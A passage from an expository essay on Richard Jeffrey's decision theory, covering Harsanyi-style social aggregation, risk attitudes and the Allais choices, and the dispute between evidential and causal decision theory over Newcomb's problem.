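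Bradley's conditionals also can't obey ordinary Boolean logic. He takes the degree of belief in "if f then g" to be the conditional probability of g given f. David Lewis and others proved that this is impossible, except in trivial cases, if conditionals behave like ordinary propositions. Many philosophers responded by giving up the link with conditional probability, but Bradley keeps it because he thinks it matches how people reason with conditionals.

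### Starting from belief

The third remedy is to treat the agent's probabilities as given and ask only what her preferences add. If P is fixed, c must be 0, and only the unit and zero of value are left to choose. In the discussion under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a commenter suggests skipping Bolker's axioms and adding the value formula to the ordinary axioms of probability. The commenter points out that deriving probabilities from preferences doesn't show that preferences are more basic, since other theorems go in the opposite direction.

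Meacham and Weisberg (2011) go further and argue that representation theorems can't explain what degrees of belief are, or justify the rule that they should obey the laws of probability. Anyone who agrees has little reason to worry about Bolker's result, because it shows a limit on what preferences reveal, and on this view preferences were never the source of the agent's beliefs. But this remedy gives up one of the theory's attractions, since Bolker's theorem can no longer be used to show why beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Joyce's remedy has the same drawback, though he still uses preferences to limit which beliefs are coherent.

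Another commenter in the same discussion describes the lack of uniqueness as a built-in form of imprecision. This describes what an observer knows, but it describes the agent less well, because the woman with the current map has a precise estimate of the flood risk even though her ranking is consistent with any figure from 5% to 50%.

### Adding up several people's values

The choice of c doesn't affect how one person ranks anything, but it matters when we try to combine several people's preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about this. As Pivato and Tchouante (2024) state it, if everyone in a society and a social planner all maximise expected utility, and the planner respects a Pareto condition, then the planner's utility function is a weighted average of everyone else's. The Pareto condition requires the planner to be indifferent between two prospects whenever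 everyone else is, and to prefer one if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Harsanyi saw the theorem as a strong argument for utilitarianism.

Harsanyi assumed that everyone knew the same objective probabilities. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people's beliefs differ, and later attributed this failure to "spurious unanimity". For example, Ann thinks it will rain and Bob thinks it will not, so both want to bet £100 with each other on the weather, even though one of them will lose what the other wins. They agree only because their differences in belief and in interest cancel out.

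Some economists avoid the problem by asking the planner to respect only people's preferences about final outcomes, since those don't depend on anyone's beliefs. This isn't possible in Jeffrey's theory, because Bolker's algebra contains no final outcomes, so Broome uses that theory to test Harsanyi's theorem.

Broome assumes that individual and social preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms and that social preferences satisfy the Pareto condition. He also assumes that for each person there is a proposition that everyone else ranks equal with the certain proposition but she does not. It follows that society's probability for a proposition multiplied by society's value for it is a weighted sum of the corresponding products for individuals. We can make all the weights equal to 1 by choosing the right unit of value for each person.

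Ann's value for a proposition is her product divided by her probability, and society's value is its product divided by its own probability. The values therefore add up only if these probabilities are the same. Bradley (2003), in *Axiomatic Bayesian Utilitarianism*, also shows that identical individual probabilities are necessary and sufficient for the utilitarian sum, and that they follow from a Pareto condition if the rankings are separable in a certain sense.

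Broome had expected the freedom to vary c to help, because it gives us more utility functions to choose from when we look for a set that adds up, but it turned out to be an obstacle. In one of his counterexamples, shown in the table as four cases, Ann and Bob agree about every probability and society still doesn't have to be utilitarian.

| Case | Ann's value | Bob's value | Their probability | Society's probability | Society's value |
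|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 |

If a proposition is worth x to Ann and y to Bob, it is worth 2(x + y) / (4 + x − y) to society. This value rises whenever x or y rises, so society satisfies the Pareto condition. But no choice of c for each of them makes the three sets of probabilities agree. Cases 2 and 4 are worth 0 to society, so their social probabilities can't change. Ann can match those two probabilities only with c = 0.5, and Bob only with c = −0.5. Ann's probability for case 1 then becomes 0.125, and Bob's becomes 0.375.

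Broome excludes such cases by replacing the weak assumption about indifference with two much stronger ones. First, for each person and any proposition, there must be another proposition that she finds equally good and that everyone else is indifferent about. Second, everyone's preferences must be unbounded above and below.

On propositions that matter only to Ann, society's probabilities must have the form P × (cV + 1), where P is her probability and V is her value. In the example, c is 0.25 for Ann and −0.25 for Bob. The first assumption guarantees that such propositions cover Ann's whole range of values. If that range has no upper or lower limit, c must be 0, so society must share her probabilities for these propositions. The same is true of everyone else, and Broome proves that the agreement extends to all propositions.

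The second assumption isn't enough by itself. In another of Broome's counterexamples, two people have unbounded preferences but different probabilities. Their interests are so aligned that any proposition worth more than 1 to one of them is worth more than 1 to the other. Nothing can then be worth 2 to one and 0 to the other, so the first assumption fails. Coherent social preferences can satisfy the Pareto condition here, but none of them can be utilitarian, because nobody's probabilities can change.

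Broome finds both assumptions hard to believe. Nearly everyone ranks nuclear war close to the bottom, and the first assumption requires something that one person ranks just as low and nobody else minds. It would also be a large coincidence if everyone's preferences were unbounded. He suspects that Harsanyi's theorem needs less in other theories because they require people to rank gambles that could never take place, and those rankings fix c in advance. If so, the theorem's support for utilitarianism depends partly on preferences about impossible gambles.

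Broome is more confident in a version of the theorem that concerns what is good for people rather than what they prefer. He argues that judging how good an uncertain prospect is for someone already requires probabilities that are the same for everyone. Those shared probabilities replace the two strong assumptions, so the sum needs only the weak one, that for each person something matters only to her.

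## How does the theory treat gambles and attitudes to risk?

Other versions of expected utility theory derive an agent's beliefs and desires from how she would rank gambles, including some that could never take place. Jeffrey's theory starts without gambles but can add them as propositions about chance. It then leaves open how much an agent may mind taking a risk.

### How gambles measure utility

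The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built their theory on lotteries, which offer outcomes with known chances. Suppose a woman prefers A to B and B to C. To measure B, we look for a lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as getting B for sure. In an example from Stefánsson and Bradley's *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2017), that lottery has a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C. If A has a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, the lottery and B both have a utility of 0.75.

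Under this method, the utility of a lottery is always linear in its chances, so an extra 1% chance of A adds the same amount whether A was unlikely or nearly certain. If the woman prefers $5 to an even chance of $10 or nothing, the only explanation the theory allows is that the first $5 is worth more to her than the next $5. Stefánsson and Bradley think this confuses how much someone values more of a good with how she feels about risk. They illustrate this with a story from Bengt Hansson, in which a professional gambler won't swap his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. He doesn't mind risk, but he has no use for extra copies. Someone else might refuse the same swap because she hates gambling, and the method would treat the two alike.

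Savage's theory doesn't require known chances, but the agent must rank even more gambles, one for every possible way of assigning outcomes to states.

### Gambles that could never take place

Broome describes a gamble that produces fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin toss can do this, so a person ranking the gamble has to imagine that the weather has different causes. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* raises the same objection to an act that lets a coin flip control whether there is a nuclear attack. According to Broome, Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it lets people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what.

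Jeffrey's agent can still rank "the coin lands heads and the weather is fine, or it lands tails and the weather is wet", but the weights on the two parts come from her own probabilities rather than from the coin, as in the earlier example of the coin and the move.

A defender can reply that gambles are only a measuring device. Physicists reason about frictionless planes without building any, and a woman can say how she would feel if a coin toss decided whether her home floods. Her answer would also supply information missing from her ranking of ordinary propositions, and so settle her probabilities.

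This reply works well for money and numbered tickets, because an organiser can attach a prize to a ticket without changing anything else the agent cares about. It works less well for floods, because if a coin could flood her home, the woman might suspect that someone was controlling the river, and she might dislike that more than the flood. Her answer measures what we want only if she ignores whatever else would have to be different for a coin to cause a flood. Bradley's pairs of conditionals, described in the last section, raise the same difficulty when the coin couldn't decide the matter.

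### Averaging and independence

Under independence, the main axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a lottery L is at least as good as a lottery L′ exactly when a mixture of L and a third lottery M is at least as good as a mixture of L′ and M in the same proportions. This must hold for every M and for all proportions except those that give M all the weight.

Broome notes that independence slightly resembles averaging, since it implies that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. But independence implies this for mixtures in any proportions, whereas averaging covers only the proportions set by the agent's own probabilities. Unlike averaging, independence also determines how she should rank two different mixtures that share a part.

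The move to the coast shows the difference. Moving without a flood is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.4. We can join it to each of the two ways of staying, with a flood and without one.

| Joined to "I move and my home does not flood" | Its probability | Value of the "or" proposition | Value of an even lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| I stay and my home does not flood (−2.5) | 0.4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
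| I stay and my home floods (−10) | 0.1 | 6 | 0 |

The lotteries in the last column keep the order of the two ways of staying, as independence requires, but the "or" propositions reverse it. Staying with a flood, though worse, is also less likely, so it lowers the value of its "or" proposition less.

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, accept that averaging resembles the least controversial part of the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence. This principle says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, replacing that outcome with another shared one must not change which act the agent prefers. But Mongin and Baccelli consider it a drawback that averaging excludes events with probability zero, which Savage's theory allows. A fair comparison must also include impartiality, which serves much of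 the purpose that independence serves in other theories.

### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The expected payment is (1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + ..., or $1 + $1 + $1 + ..., which grows without limit. A person who cared only about expected money should pay any sum to play once, yet few people would pay much.

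The traditional answer is that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. This resolves the game as stated, but not a version whose prizes are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on to the player. If her values have no upper limit, such prizes exist, and a theory that allows every gamble must allow this one.

Jeffrey discussed the game in a chapter of *The Logic of Decision* called "Boundedness; Causality". He answered that anyone who offers the game is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. In his theory, the value of playing depends on what the player thinks she would receive. Suppose she thinks the bank would pay at most $2^30, or about $1.07 billion. The first 30 tosses add $1 each to the expected payment, and the remaining chance of 1 in 2^30 adds another $1, so the game is worth $31.

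But the player may not be certain that the offer is a lie. If she gives even a one in a trillion probability to a genuine offer of prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, playing has infinite value for her. Bolker's axioms exclude infinite values, so she would have to leave the genuine game out of her algebra.

Unbounded values can also cause problems when nobody offers a game. Suppose an endless list of exclusive cases has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and case n is worth 2^n/n if n is odd and −2^n/n if n is even. Multiplying each probability by its value gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. The sum of these products approaches about 0.69 in this order, but about 0.35 if we repeatedly add one positive product and then two negative ones. The cases have no natural order, so the proposition that covers them all has no definite value.

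No ranking that satisfies Bolker's axioms can contain this list, because his algebra would include the proposition that one of the odd-numbered cases is true, and that proposition would have infinite value. Values can still be unbounded if the extreme cases are rare enough. For example, if cases worth 2, 4, 8 and so on have probabilities of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, their average value is only 3. But if an agent with these values came to think the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the average would become infinite. Bounded values prevent this, but then preferences don't fully determine the probabilities.

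### Gambles as propositions about chance

Stefánsson and Bradley point out that Jeffrey's basic theory can't describe attitudes to lotteries, because none of its propositions describe lotteries. They add propositions about objective chances, such as "the chance that I win $100 is 0.5". A lottery is then a proposition that states the chance of each outcome in a partition. The new and original propositions together form a Boolean algebra, so Bolker's theorem applies to them if the agent's preferences satisfy his axioms.

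A chance is a feature of the world, whereas a probability in Jeffrey's theory measures belief. The value formula makes value linear in the agent's probabilities but not in chances. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, prove that value is also linear in chances given two further assumptions.

Let L be the proposition that there is a 0.5 chance of winning $100 and a 0.5 chance of winning nothing. The value formula gives

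V(L) = P(win|L)V(win and L) + P(lose|L)V(lose and L).

The first assumption is the Principal Principle, which comes from David Lewis. It says that an agent's probability for an event, given that its chance is x, should be x. Both conditional probabilities are therefore 0.5. The second assumption, Chance Neutrality, says that once an outcome is settled, its earlier chance doesn't matter. "I win and L" is then worth the same as "I win", and likewise for losing. The result is

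V(L) = 0.5V(win) + 0.5V(lose).

The same steps work for any finite list of prizes and chances.

Stefánsson and Bradley accept the Principal Principle, which says that a person's degrees of belief should match the chances she knows. In their example, Alice wants to win $100 and knows that one lottery gives her a 0.3 chance and another a 0.2 chance. If her degrees of belief in winning were reversed, she would choose the worse lottery. The principle doesn't apply when she has better information than the chances, such as a reliable oracle's report of how the draw will turn out.

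Stefánsson and Bradley reject Chance Neutrality as a requirement of rationality, with two examples. Ann, a mountain climber, doesn't want to die but values a climb partly because it is dangerous. Bob doesn't want his father's spare watch. He would object if his father simply gave it to his sibling, but would be satisfied if a coin toss decided who got it. A defender of neutrality could say that Ann really wants excitement. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that she wouldn't value a simulated climb as highly, even if it was just as exciting.

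A past chance can also matter as evidence. If a patient learns that her disease is extremely rare, she may conclude that nobody has developed a treatment. To set such cases aside, Stefánsson and Bradley restate neutrality for complete descriptions of everything except the chances, and the proof still holds.

### What linearity requires of cautious people

If value is linear in chance, all caution about money has to come from the declining value of extra money. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that this has extreme consequences, and Stefánsson and Bradley use his result against linearity. If a person refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 however rich she is, the 11th dollar she might gain must be worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the 10th dollar she might lose. She would still refuse if she were $21 richer, so the 32nd dollar gained is worth at most (10/11)² as much, and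 the 200th at most (10/11)^10, or about 39%. Extra money loses its value so quickly that she must refuse an even chance of losing $145 or winning any amount, however large.

Few people would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, but another of Rabin's results doesn't require that. If a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever she has less than $300,000, then when she has $290,000 she must also refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. One could conclude that refusing the small bets is the mistake, since accepting many of them would probably make her richer. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that most people see nothing irrational in modest caution.

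Without Chance Neutrality, a person can be cautious for another reason. Suppose each dollar is worth 1 to a woman, but winning $100 by luck is worth only 95 to her and losing after having had a chance is worth −15. An even chance of $100 is then worth (0.5 × 95) + (0.5 × −15) = 40, so she prefers $50 for sure while still obeying the value formula. Stefánsson (2017), in *Gambling with Death*, also argues that people may reasonably care more about a given change in the risk of death at some levels of risk than at others, which linearity rules out.

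Choices alone don't always show whether an attitude concerns money or chance. Stefánsson and Bradley report median answers from a study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people put a cash value on different chances of winning $100:

| Chance of $100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent cash | $14 | $25 | $36 | $52 | $78 |

People valued an even chance of $100 at $36, which is less than $50, so they seem to dislike the risk. But if the value of a sum is its square root, $100 has a value of 10 and $36 has a value of 6, so the even chance is worth more than half the value of the prize.

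A person with these values would rather bet on a fair coin than on one that has either two heads or two tails, even if she thought heads equally likely with either. The fair coin gives her a 50% chance of $100, which is worth 6 to her. The other coin gives her a chance of either 0% or 100%, worth 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, uses this idea to explain why people often prefer known chances to unknown ones. Many theorists had taken that preference to refute theories like Jeffrey's.

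### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais raised the best-known challenge to linearity. In the version that Stefánsson and Bradley use, a person chooses first between lotteries L1 and L2, and then between lotteries L3 and L4. Each lottery is decided by drawing one of 100 tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
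| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. No utility function u for money fits both preferences. If we leave out tickets 12–100, which pay the same within each pair, the first preference requires

0.11u($1 million) > 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u($0),

and the second requires the opposite.

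Allais meant this as an argument about what is rational, not just as a prediction of what people would do. According to *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021), he gave two reasons for the common pattern. The first is that it can be sensible to take a large gain that is certain. The second is that a 1% chance of nothing matters more when a gain would otherwise be certain than when there is already an 89% chance of nothing. Savage thought the pattern was a mistake, and according to *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015), Jeffrey agreed.

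Averaging alone is compatible with the pattern. Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million are worth 0, 10 and 11.5 to the earlier agent who counts disappointments double. By her rule, L1 is worth about 9.95 and L2 is worth 10, while L3 is worth about 0.61 and L4 about 0.58. She therefore makes the common choices, L2 over L1 and L3 over L4. Her values satisfy averaging but violate both independence and impartiality.

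### "Nothing, when a million was certain"

An agent who satisfies Bolker's axioms can also make the common choices if she distinguishes two ways of winning nothing. If she chose L1 and draws ticket 1, she gets nothing after turning down a certain million. If she chose L3, she gets nothing when she would probably have got nothing anyway. These are different propositions, so they can have different values.

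Suppose ordinary nothing is worth 0, $1 million is worth 10, $5 million is worth 12, and nothing when a million was certain is worth −20. Then:

- L1 is worth (0.01 × −20) + (0.10 × 12) + (0.89 × 10) = 9.9
- L2 is worth 10
- L3 is worth 0.10 × 12 = 1.2
- L4 is worth 0.11 × 10 = 1.1

The common choices now have the higher values, but only if the bad case is much worse than ordinary nothing. With these numbers, the bad case must be worth less than −10. If $5 million were worth 15, the bad case would have to be worth less than −40.

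Bradley and Stefánsson connect this with an example about fairness from the economist Peter Diamond. Ann and Bob need the same kidney equally, and many people think a fair lottery is better than giving it to either of them. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the lottery's value can't be higher than both. It can be higher if "Ann gets it after a fair lottery" is better than "Ann gets it". Savage's theory has trouble with this outcome because, unlike Jeffrey's, it requires an act that produces the outcome in every state, and a lottery that Ann is sure to win isn't fair.

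Bradley and Stefánsson add propositions about what would have happened, such as "Bob would have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails", because they don't think labelling outcomes "fair" or "with regret" is enough. The value of what does happen can then depend on what might have happened instead, which covers both Bob's chance of a kidney and the forgone million.

### Can redescription excuse any choice?

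If every puzzling choice can be explained by describing its outcomes in more detail, the theory may rule out no choices. Baccelli and Mongin quote Tversky's warning that without limits on redescription, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Two wins of $1 million that differ only in the colour of the ticket would then count as the same outcome, if nobody has reason to care about the colour. The proposal also makes rationality depend on what is worth caring about, which many decision theorists want to leave to the agent.

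The philosopher James Dreier objected that a reason someone could have may not be the agent's own. For example, a guest might take the middle slice of cake when there are three sizes but the smallest when there are two. Politeness would explain this, because she leaves the largest slice both times. But politeness doesn't make her choices consistent if she doesn't care about it. Dreier proposed instead to distinguish outcomes exactly when the agent prefers one to the other. Philip Pettit similarly proposed to distinguish them by whether they differ in properties the agent wants or wants to avoid.

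Baccelli and Mongin prefer Dreier's test to Broome's but doubt that we can always apply it. A guest can tell us whether she was being polite, but someone making the Allais choices may say that she feared regret without telling us which outcomes she distinguishes. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends leaving these distinctions to the agent, on the ground that standard decision theory assumes a problem's description already includes everything relevant to her. On this view, whether the description is legitimate is a separate question.

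Baccelli and Mongin also complain that the usual redescription is incomplete. If regret matters for ticket 1 in L1, it should matter wherever another choice would have paid more. Someone who chose L3 and draws ticket 1 would have won a million with L4, so she has as much reason for regret as someone who chose L1. The difference must be that the person who chose L1 gave up a certainty, since both missed out on the same million.

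Mongin and Baccelli argue for this point by splitting the draw into two stages. The first stage decides whether the ticket is among the first 11, and the second decides which of the 11 it is. Someone who reaches the second stage and loses has missed $5 million whichever lottery she chose, and they say that "bygones are bygones". She could answer that what she gave up before the draw still matters to her, just as it still matters to Bob whether he had a chance of the watch. Jeffrey's theory allows this answer, but the answer conflicts with Chance Neutrality, so it isn't a defense of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for lotteries over money.

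Some theorists would rather leave the outcomes alone and change the rule for evaluating lotteries, as existing theories of regret and disappointment do. Schwarz would try to keep the usual rule and put limits on the utility function, but accepts that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes.

Limits of this kind would let us test a redescription against further choices. Suppose that getting nothing when she could have had a certain million is always worth −20 to the woman. She should then give up a certain million, worth 10, for a 95% chance of $5 million and a 5% chance of nothing, which is worth (0.95 × 12) + (0.05 × −20) = 10.4. She should refuse once the risk of nothing exceeds 6.25%. If she refuses at 5%, the description doesn't fit her. She could reply that nothing after a 5% risk is a different proposition from nothing after a 1% risk, with a different value. Jeffrey's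 theory allows this, so the test works only if something further connects the two values, such as a fixed relation between the size of a chance and its value.

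## Should one choose the act with the highest value?

Under the evidential rule, an agent should choose the available act with the highest value. The rule works well for the student deciding whether to study, since studying would help her pass. It becomes controversial when an act is a sign of something good but does not help cause it.

### The twin dilemma

Broome takes his main example from David Lewis. A player and her twin must each act nice or nasty, and each cares only about her own benefit. They think very much alike and know it, so the player expects her twin to do whatever she does. The table shows the player's benefits.

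| | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| Player acts nice | 5 | 0 |
| Player acts nasty | 7 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the twin does the same as the player, whichever act the player chooses. Then

- V(nice) = 5p + 0 × (1 − p) = 5p
- V(nasty) = 1 × p + 7 × (1 − p) = 7 − 6p

Acting nice has the higher value when p is greater than 7/11, or about 0.64. If p is 0.9, acting nice is worth 4.5 and acting nasty 1.6, so according to the evidential rule, the player should act nice.

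Broome reports that most people think this is the wrong choice. If the twin acts nice, the player gets 7 by acting nasty and only 5 by acting nice. If the twin acts nasty, she gets 1 by acting nasty and 0 by acting nice. Acting nasty is better in both cases, so she doesn't need to know which one she is in. If the twin acts nice with probability q, whichever act the player chooses, then acting nice is worth 5q and acting nasty is worth 7q + (1 − q) = 1 + 6q. Acting nasty is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every possible q.

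The two calculations use the same benefits but weight them by different probabilities. In the first, the probability that the twin acts nice is 0.9 if the player acts nice and 0.1 if she acts nasty. Causal theorists object that the player has no influence over her twin, so she should use the same probability for both acts. Her case differs from the student's, because studying did affect the student's result and she was wrong to ignore that.

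### Newcomb's problem and its relatives

Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with the prediction in place of the twin's act. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever choice the agent makes, taking one box is worth $1,000,000R and taking both is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000R. The evidential rule therefore favours one box whenever R is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

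Broome thinks such cases are common in economics. For example, a worker who cares only about her own interests is deciding whether to join a union. If she stays out, she gets the benefits the union wins without paying dues, so staying out is better for her however many others join. But she is much like other workers, so her joining would be a sign that many of them will join too.

In Broome's other example, a government is deciding whether to expand the money supply. If the public expects an expansion, expanding causes inflation and holding back causes a depression. If the public doesn't expect one, expanding increases employment and holding back changes nothing. Expanding is better in both cases, but the public has probably predicted whatever the government will do. The evidential rule therefore compares inflation with no change and favours holding back.

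The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up much richer on average. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational people, and that each person who took one box would have got $1,000 more by taking both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can agree that a person should prepare for the problem by becoming someone who takes one box, because this may influence the prediction. After the prediction, she still gains $1,000 by taking both boxes.

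Most people who take both boxes face an empty closed box and would have got nothing by taking it alone, so their lower average winnings are weaker evidence for one-boxing than they seem. One-boxers can reply that we should judge a rule for choosing by how well its followers do, but this changes the question from which act is best now to which kind of person it is best to be.

### Replacing conditional probability with causal supposition

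As Joyce's treatment of small worlds showed, a causal theorist can keep Jeffrey's algebra and change only the probabilities used to assess an act. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, writes both rules as sums over all states S. The evidential rule multiplies V(A and S) by P(S|A), and the causal rule multiplies it by PA(S), the agent's probability for S on the supposition that she does A. If she is certain that A has no influence on S, then PA(S) = P(S), so in the twin dilemma q is the same for both acts.

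Fusco illustrates the difference with watches. If a woman who doesn't know how wealthy she is learns that she owns a Rolex instead of a Timex, she should become more confident that she is rich, because mostly rich people own Rolexes. If she supposes that she buys a Rolex instead of a Timex, she should think herself more likely to be poor, because a Rolex costs much more.

Causal theorists differ over what PA should be. The earliest versions used the probability of a conditional such as "if I took the bet, I would win". Gallow shows that this can fail, using a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is neither true that the coin would land heads if the agent took the bet nor true that it would land tails, both conditionals have probability zero. The formula then gives the bet a value of zero, although she is certain to lose at least $99. Lewis avoided this by asking what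 the chances would be if she took the bet. Joyce and Howard Sobel allow even those chances to be indeterminate.

For a long time, the evidential theory had a better foundation than the causal theory because Bolker's theorem supported it. Allan Gibbard had derived a causal theory from Savage's axioms, and Brad Armendt had derived one from Fishburn's. Joyce objects that both derivations inherit the impossible acts that Savage's and Fishburn's theories require. His own theorem uses an agent's confidence and preferences under suppositions. The agent must be able to compare how likely and how good "X, supposing C" and "Y, supposing D" are.

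Joyce first considers each supposition separately. If the agent's rankings under it satisfy axioms like Bolker's and axioms for confidence, she has a probability and a scale of value under that supposition. He then joins the scales. Suppose two propositions that differ in value under C are each exactly as good as some proposition under D. These two matches determine how to convert one scale into the other, just as the freezing and boiling points of water determine how to convert Celsius into Fahrenheit. The other axioms ensure that a chain of such overlaps connects every supposition and that the conversions agree with the rest of her rankings. Her probabilities are then unique, and so are her values once we choose a zero and a unit.

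Evidential and causal theorists can both use the theorem. Evidential theorists require suppositions to work like conditional probabilities, while causal theorists require them to reflect the agent's causal beliefs. The theorem removes the evidential theory's advantage, but it gives no reason to favor one kind of supposition over the other when choosing an act. It also doesn't derive causal beliefs from preferences alone, since it starts with the agent's confidence as well.

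### Can the evidential rule reach the causal answer?

Some evidential theorists accept the rule's advice. Sobel, in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, sums up their answer as "Just one box for me, thank you." Others argue that an ideal agent who applied the rule properly would take both boxes.

One way to argue for this is the "tickle" defence, which is easiest to see with Fisher's smoking gene. Suppose smoking is harmless and worth 1 to a woman, while cancer is worth −100. Carriers of the gene have a 20% risk of cancer and everyone else has a 1% risk. Half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers carry the gene. The risk of cancer is then 10.5% given that she smokes and 2.9% given that she doesn't, so smoking is worth 1 − 10.5 = −9.5 and not smoking is worth −2.9.

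Now suppose the gene makes people smoke only by giving them an urge, and she notices that she has it. If half of the people with the urge carry the gene, whether or not they smoke, her risk is 10.5% either way. Smoking is still worth −9.5, but not smoking is now worth −10.5, so the evidential rule recommends smoking, as the causal rule does.

The defence depends on the agent noticing whatever connects her act with the bad state. A predictor might rely on something she can't detect. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that any common cause has to work through her beliefs and desires, which an ideal agent knows. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) notes that critics have judged such defences a failure, but that Simon Huttegger has since reconciled the two rules using a model of deliberation. Even if the model succeeds, the reconciliation holds only for agents who deliberate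 as the model describes.

Skyrms says that Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the best act isn't always the one with the highest conditional expected utility. Jeffrey's first remedy was ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, no other act would have a higher value. This test separates deciding from acting, because the agent might decide on one act but slip and do another.

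Suppose the twin's act matches the player's decision 90% of the time, whether or not the player carries the decision out. The values are then:

| Player's decision | Value of acting nice | Value of acting nasty |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Nasty | 0.5 | 1.6 |

A player who has decided to act nice would do better by slipping, so acting nice is not ratifiable. Acting nasty is.

The result would differ if the twin's act tended to match the player's final act, even when the player slipped. Acting nice would then be worth 4.5 and acting nasty 1.6, whatever she had decided, so only acting nice would be ratifiable. Replying that a slip has no influence on the twin would mean using the causal theorist's argument. Jeffrey later came to doubt ratifiability. Joyce doesn't find those doubts compelling. But he argues that valid arguments from ratifiability already presuppose causal decision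 theory, and the example supports him.

Pruss (2025) explicitly combines the two ideas. Under his rule, an option is permissible if causal decision theory would permit it given the agent's probabilities conditional on her choosing it. The rule favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but sometimes no option is permissible, which Pruss admits is weird. In Death in Damascus, for example, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the man will go. Whichever city the man chooses, he has reason to think the other is safer.

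### Are Newcomb problems real decisions?

Jeffrey later argued that Newcomb problems are not decisions. In *Decision*, he uses changes in a person's probabilities to tell whether she sees one event as promoting another. Suppose the player begins with an even chance of acting nice, so that her twin has an even chance too, and p is 0.9. If she thinks her act will influence her twin, she will keep p at 0.9 as she makes up her mind to act nice, and the probability that her twin acts nice will rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If she sees her act as a mere symptom, she will keep her twin's probability at 0.5. The probability that her twin acts nice given that she does must then fall to 0.5 by the time she is certain of her own act.

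The agent in a Newcomb problem has too much evidence of a correlation to stop believing in it in this way. Jeffrey concluded that she can't see her choice as a cause of what happens, and so can't see herself as choosing freely.

Joyce replies that an agent can create new evidence about what she will do. However strongly the player's past suggests that she will act nice, deciding to act nasty gives her better evidence that she will act nasty. She can therefore see herself as free, and the problem is a real decision for her. If he is right, Newcomb problems are counterexamples to the evidential rule after all.

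The evidential theorist Huw Price instead holds that an agent treats the acts she is considering as independent of everything except their effects. On this view, the player's act tells her nothing about her twin, so the evidential rule also recommends acting nasty. But the player can ignore evidence about what she will do, which bears on P(nice), without ignoring evidence about how likely her twin is to act nice given that she does. Price needs a further reason for her to ignore the second kind of evidence.

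### Can an agent predict her own choice?

Jeffrey's theory gives a probability to every proposition, including the acts an agent is deliberating about. Wolfgang Spohn thought it absurd for a person to have probabilities for acts under her control. Isaac Levi agreed, and his slogan was that "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One argument for this view, made by Liu and Price in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), is that a bet can't measure how likely an agent thinks her own act is. If someone offers a woman $100 if she moves to the coast, the offer just makes moving worth $100 more. Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts the point but thinks it shows only that probabilities and betting odds can differ.

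Levi also argued that rules of choice would be useless to an agent who assigns probabilities to her own acts. Hájek reconstructs the argument in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* as follows. If the agent is rational, she must be certain that she will choose rationally, so she rules out every irrational option. An option she has ruled out is no longer available to her. All her available options are therefore rational, and a rule of choice can't exclude any of them.

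Hájek rejects several of these steps. A rational agent may doubt that she will choose rationally, especially if she has made mistakes before. Even if she is certain that she will, she may still need to deliberate to find out which option is rational. And a diner who is certain that she will order red wine can still order white.

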